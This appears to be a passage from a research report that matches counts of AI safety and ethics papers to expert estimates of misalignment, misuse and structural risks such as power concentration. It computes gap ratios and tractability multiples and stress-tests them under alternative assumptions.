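A much larger group has agreed on what to study but not on what to study first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the conclusions of a May 2026 meeting with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government safety institutes.

They list research priorities for seven areas of policy:

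- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical security
- child safety and image-based abuse
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- the safety of models that anyone can download
- loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development

The list gives no rank, score or cost for its seven areas or the priorities within them. Casper and Mindermann report high overall agreement but acknowledge that contributors disagree about how best to prioritize the research. Agreeing on an unranked list is fairly easy because nobody has to give anything up. The list also covers only technical research, and none of the seven areas is mainly about power concentration.

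Some of the priorities, such as harder tests of cyberattack capabilities and tests of several agents working together, were also favorites in the survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Casper and Mindermann note that researchers have already made progress on conflict and collusion between simpler AI agents but haven't yet adapted their methods to the most advanced systems. This progress is a good reason to think multi-agent safety is tractable.

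They are more cautious about scalable oversight. Developers could use its methods to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor, so oversight research might worsen the original danger.

Most of the list follows danger more closely than tractability, since Casper and Mindermann explain many of the priorities by citing recent incidents or new capabilities. Child safety is an exception. AI-generated sexual abuse material and fake nude images have increased greatly, but Casper and Mindermann describe the science for preventing them as comparatively mature. The main obstacle is that companies haven't adopted common standards and safeguards. Casper and Mindermann say the same about watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-generated content, and add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

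In such cases, a harm can deserve only a small share of research even when the total effort against it is far too small, because the missing work is regulation, enforcement and engineering. Research is still necessary for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody yet has a reliable way to prevent that.

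## Where the gap is widest once risks are matched to research

The figures that support each view come from different counts. The calculations below put them on one scale by matching the 2,182 safety papers Silva counted to misalignment, misuse and structural risk, then comparing the results with the Delphi panel's estimates. The matchings and the comparison are this report's own, not those of Silva or Saeri and colleagues. Accidents are missing because Silva put most research on ordinary reliability in a separate class.

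### Two ways to match papers to risks

A strict matching counts a subject only if most of its papers clearly target one source of risk. A generous matching also counts subjects that could help address that source, even if many of their papers have another purpose.

| Risk source | Strict matching | Papers | Generous matching adds | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Scalable oversight, agent foundations, scheming and deception, model organisms, control | 169 (7.7%) | Interpretability, alignment training, monitoring | 1,346 (61.7%) |
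| Misuse | Dangerous-capability evaluations, biorisk | 12 (0.5%) | Red-teaming, safeguards | 558 (25.6%) |
| Structural risk | Governance group | 28 (1.3%) | Multi-agent safety | 47 (2.2%) |
| Not matched | All other subjects | 1,973 (90.4%) | | 231 (10.6%) |

The 231 unmatched papers are about adversarial robustness, auditing, and tests for harmful or unreliable output, and could help against several sources of risk at once. The governance group includes one paper on AI welfare, which isn't really a structural risk, but removing the paper would hardly change the results.

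In this debate, the number 28 refers to two groups of papers that don't overlap. One is the governance group, and the other is the papers on scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations, control and biorisk. The strict matching puts 16 papers from the second group under misalignment and 12 under misuse. Someone who wants more work on power concentration and someone who wants more on catastrophic risks can therefore both say that their subject has only 28 papers.

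### Gap ratios for the three sources

Comparing papers with danger requires a danger estimate for each source of risk. The simplest option is to use the chance of catastrophe by 2030 from one leading Delphi risk per source: misalignment itself (about 17%), weapons and cyberattacks for misuse (21.0%), and power centralization for structural risk (18.0%). These add up to 56, so misalignment accounts for 30% of the stated danger among the three.

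Under strict matching, 169 of the 209 matched papers (81%) fall under misalignment. Dividing 81% by 30% gives a gap ratio of 2.7. Each source can be matched strictly or generously, which gives eight combinations, and the last column of the table shows the lowest and highest ratios among them.

| Risk source | Share of stated danger | Ratio, all strict | Ratio, all generous | Range over eight combinations |
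|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 30% | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.7–3.2 |
| Misuse | 38% | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.02–2.0 |
| Structural risk | 32% | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.05–0.64 |

Only structural risk has a ratio below 1 in every combination. Misuse has the widest gap when every source is matched strictly, but its ratio can rise to 2.0 because red-teaming and safeguards account for 546 of its 558 papers. Silva's subject labels don't show whether those papers help prevent attacks with weapons, in which case misuse research may be plentiful, or mostly stop chatbots from being rude, in which case it is very scarce.

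Misalignment falls below 1 only if research is matched to it strictly and to misuse generously. That combination makes sense for someone who doubts that interpretability will ever expose a deceptive model but believes that jailbreak research keeps dangerous instructions from criminals. On that view, misalignment has somewhat too few papers, but structural risk has a much larger shortfall.

### How tractable misalignment work would have to be

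Greater tractability could still justify the gap. With logarithmic returns and the strict matching, the present division of papers is right only if

tractability of misalignment work ÷ tractability of power concentration work = (169 ÷ 28) × (18 ÷ 17) ≈ 6.4

With the generous count of 1,346 misalignment papers, misalignment work would have to be about 51 times as tractable as work on structural risks. Counting multi-agent safety as structural lowers that figure to 30, and lowers the figure from the stricter count to 3.8. The range across both matchings is therefore about 4 to 51 times.

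These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Every paper represents the same amount of effort.
- Each paper reduces only one risk.
- All of the governance papers count toward power concentration.
- A catastrophe from either risk would be equally bad.
- Nobody outside these conferences works on either risk.

The third assumption makes the gap look smaller than it is, because some governance papers probably deal with other dangers. The last assumption is false, and correcting it could narrow the gap considerably.

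The danger estimates matter less. The 17% for misalignment comes from rounded figures, so the true mean could be from about 16% to 18%, which would put the strict result between 6.0 and 6.8. The confidence interval for power centralization is wider and gives a strict result between 4.3 and 8.8.

The assumption about returns to extra effort has a much larger effect. If returns shrink slowly, misalignment work needs to be only 2.6 to 7.3 times as tractable. If they shrink quickly, it needs to be about 39 to 2,400 times as tractable. The range is so wide that the exact multiples mean little, but all are above 1.

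There is little direct evidence that misalignment is so much easier to reduce than power centralization. The Delphi estimates with practical mitigation imply that it is only about 1.2 times as responsive, far less than the 3.8 times required even under the most favorable paper count. However, those estimates cover much more than research.

A better defense of the present division of research is that misalignment is more dangerous than the Delphi figures imply. Assuming the two risks are equally tractable, the division found by the strict count would make sense if misalignment were about six times as dangerous as power concentration. Many safety researchers could believe that, especially if they care most about human extinction. The Delphi scale treats all outcomes above its catastrophe threshold alike, so it can't reflect a belief that misalignment is more likely to kill everyone. Under the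 generous count, misalignment would have to be 48 times as dangerous, which is much harder to defend because a permanent dictatorship would also be extremely bad.

### Trying to overturn the result

The next table changes one input at a time. Each figure is how many times as tractable misalignment work would have to be to justify the current division of research. A figure below 1 means the gap has reversed, and misalignment is the risk that gets too little research relative to its danger.

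| Change | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 51 |
| Count all the danger from "dangerous capabilities" as misalignment | 2.8 | 22 |
| Use the panel's top-three votes | At least 6.6 | At least 52 |
| Use the University College London survey, narrow definition | 5.9 | 47 |
| Use the same survey, broad definition | 2.0 | 16 |
| Add ethics papers on governance and law | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| Also add ethics papers on misinformation and labor | 0.4 | 3.1 |

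Assigning all of "dangerous capabilities" to misalignment more than doubles misalignment's danger, although part of that category covers misuse and accidents. The gap doesn't reverse even if multi-agent papers also count as structural and power centralization is set to the bottom of its confidence interval. With all three changes, misalignment work would still need to be 1.1 times as tractable.

Misalignment wasn't in the top five, so at most 21.6% of the panel chose it, compared with 23.5% for power centralization. The votes therefore widen the gap slightly, or by more if misalignment's share was well below 21.6%.

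In the University College London survey, power concentration appeared in 3.9% of answers and misalignment in 4.0% to 12.0%, depending on which codes count as misalignment. Under the strict matching, using 12.0% shrinks the gap to a factor of 2.0. But 12.0% is too high, so the true factor is probably between 2.0 and 5.9.

Some panels' results can't be used for this test. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't give a separate probability for each cause of harm. Leaders at the Summit on Existential Security judged where effort should go rather than how dangerous each risk was. Their answers already reflect how neglected each risk is, so using them to measure danger would count neglect twice.

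### Governance papers outside the safety count

Papers that Silva classed as ethics pose a much more serious challenge. They include 183 papers on governance and law, of which 140 cover regulation and standards, 25 cover AI in the public sector, and 18 cover discrimination and rights law. Adding all 183 to the 28 in the safety class raises the structural total to 211, more than the strict misalignment count. Even adding only the 140 on regulation and standards would lower the strict result to 1.1, nearly closing the gap.

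The reversal under the strict matching depends on counting all of these papers toward power centralization. Many of them could help keep power in check, since transparency rules and limits on government use of AI make abuse harder. But the count would also include a paper on technical standards for medical software, which would do little to stop a coup.

If governance papers are assumed to address a wider set of structural risks, the danger estimate should include those risks too. Adding competitive dynamics (16.6%) and governance failure (about 14%) to power centralization gives a total of 48.6, and with 211 structural papers, the strict result rises from 0.8 back to 2.3. This total probably overstates the danger that such research could reduce, because the probabilities overlap and adding them assumes that a governance paper helps equally against all three risks.

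Misalignment could also be defined more broadly by adding dangerous capabilities to its total. With both sides defined broadly, the result is 1.0 under the strict matching and 8 under the generous one. So with governance defined broadly, structural risk has a clear shortage of papers only if much of interpretability and alignment training counts as work on misalignment.

A researcher can't use the strict matching to dismiss the structural gap and also claim that misalignment is well covered. Under that matching, nine-tenths of safety papers address none of the three sources, and only 169 papers in six years address misalignment. If interpretability and alignment training do help against misalignment, counting them makes misalignment look much better covered, but the structural gap reappears.

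Many matchings between these two are also possible. When only the safety papers count, the tractability that misalignment work needs rises by about 4.5 for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of papers on interpretability, alignment training and monitoring that help against misalignment. If that share is 25%, the required tractability is about 18.

The case for adding misinformation papers is weaker. Some may be about the loss of shared facts, which could make it harder for citizens to organize against a government. Others are about deliberate propaganda, which is misuse. A method for detecting fake news also does little to change who controls AI. Not all of the 58 labor papers are about AI replacing workers, since some study the people who prepare training data. Adding these two groups is a useful stress test but probably not a fair matching.

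Misclassification is a less convincing explanation. For the strict gap to disappear without counting any ethics papers, another 151 safety papers would have to be about structural risk. That is about one in thirteen of the safety papers outside both the governance group and the strict misalignment count. Silva's two language models disagreed on the broad subject group in 15% of cases, but it is unlikely that half of those disagreements involved governance papers wrongly placed in other groups.

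### What happens if grants replace papers

Measuring research by grant money shrinks the gap more than any change to the danger estimates does. In the July 2026 compilation, technical safety received only about a third more than governance in 2023. Even if all the technical money went to misalignment, misalignment work would need to be only 1.4 times as tractable to justify this split. If less than about 70% of the technical money went to misalignment, the gap would reverse.

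Misalignment research also looks different when measured by funding. According to the same compilation, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped develop AI control, received about $32 million from two funders from 2021 to 2023. Governance as a whole received $32.3 million in those years. Silva found only two conference papers mainly about control in the entire six-year period. The sums are only roughly comparable because Redwood also does other research and the compilation doesn't record grants consistently. But they still show that conference papers can badly understate effort on both sides.

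For misuse, the gap may reverse when measured by grants instead of papers. Government institutes supplied most of the compilation's money for evaluations, and some of their work concerns weapons and cyberattacks. Only part of that money counts toward misuse, because it also covers tests for misalignment and other harms. But together with the separate funding for biosecurity, it makes the strict count of 12 papers a poor measure of how much the world does about misuse.

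General governance funding is not good evidence that power concentration gets enough funding. If only a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 went to misalignment, that would be almost nine times the size of the one public grant program on extreme power concentration that Hadshar knew of. Private grants and later programs may narrow the difference.

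### Work in law, politics and economics

The Delphi panel looked at society as a whole, so research outside computer science should count too. That includes work on competition policy and labor protections, which MIT FutureTech suggests for structural problems.

Under the strict matching, it would take 151 missing papers on structural risk over six years, or about 25 a year, to close the gap. Law and social science journals could easily have published that many about AI governance. Under the generous matching, it would take 1,397, or about 233 a year. That is plausible for AI governance in general, but not for extreme power concentration if only a few dozen people work on it.

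This calculation adds outside work only to the structural risk total. Misalignment researchers also publish outside journals, on company websites and online forums, so a complete count would raise both totals. Including law and economics journals would probably raise the structural risk total by a larger percentage, because it starts from only 28 papers.

Some technical research could also count toward structural risk. An audit for secret loyalties, for example, could help prevent a coup. Even if all 13 auditing papers were added to the generous structural count, misalignment work would still need to be about three times as tractable under the strict matching. Technical overlap would close the gap only if research in a large subject such as interpretability also helped a lot to keep power in check.

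### Discrimination, jobs and the environment

Present harms are hard to sort into the three sources, but a rough comparison is possible with the same numbers. Discrimination doesn't look short of papers compared with misalignment, since the 1,778 ethics papers on fairness and discrimination outnumber even the generous count of misalignment papers. None of the panel's risk categories on unfair or unequal treatment ranked in the top five by severity or by concern.

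But that broad category contains a narrower gap. Silva found only 254 papers focused on race and 77 that named Black or African-diaspora communities. The second figure is a minimum because the method missed some abstracts that implied such a community without naming it. Fairness methods may help people they don't name, but it is still reasonable to say that research on harm to Black people is scarce, even though fairness as a whole is well studied.

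The apparent gaps for jobs and the environment are much wider. Assuming practical mitigation, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 11% for inequality and unemployment and 12% for environmental harm, against 9% for misalignment. Silva counted 58 papers on labor and 33 on environmental and societal impact. To justify the current division of research, misalignment work would have to be 3.6 to 28 times as tractable as work on jobs, and 6.8 to 54 times as tractable as work on environmental harm. The environmental gap is nearly as wide as the gap for power centralization, which is 7.4 to 59 times in the same scenario.

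Most of the environmental gap may come from how research was matched to risks. Research on making models faster and cheaper can reduce electricity use even if its purpose is to save money, but Silva put this work under general machine learning. The reduction isn't guaranteed, because cheaper models can also increase total use. The estimate of environmental danger is also unusually weak, because that risk had the fewest raters. The gap for jobs is uncertain too, since economists who study automation mostly publish elsewhere.

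False information has a similar problem. It has 187 ethics papers, more than misalignment has under the strict count, although the panel gave it a lower chance of catastrophe (12.8%). It looks under-researched against the generous misalignment count, but Silva classed work on truthfulness with reliability. That class could easily include papers on why chatbots invent facts, and adding them to the false information count might close the gap.

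### Earlier attempts at matching

Several groups have done part of this comparison, but no published study seems to have matched research papers to risks and then compared each risk's share of the papers with an expert ranking. Strauss and colleagues came closest on the research side, because their keyword search identifies the danger more directly than a subject label does. But they chose the areas of harm themselves instead of taking them from an expert survey.

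Delaney and colleagues' analysis of company incentives helps explain why a category is small, which a gap ratio can't do. Comparing money with preprints, as the July 2026 grants compilation does, could show that a subject is underfunded, but it couldn't show whether a danger is being neglected.

A better matching could use information Silva has already collected. For each paper, the language model recorded an optional second subject and a description of the harm in at most ten words. Silva plans to release the data once the study is accepted for publication. Specialists could then divide each paper's credit among several Delphi categories and measure how often they agreed with each other. They would still have to judge many papers by their methods, because many safety abstracts don't describe any harm.

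Assessing tractability will require new evidence. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study of how effective and tractable different mitigations are. Testing the multiples calculated here would require asking the experts in that study about research separately from regulation and company practice, and about additional work rather than a complete solution.
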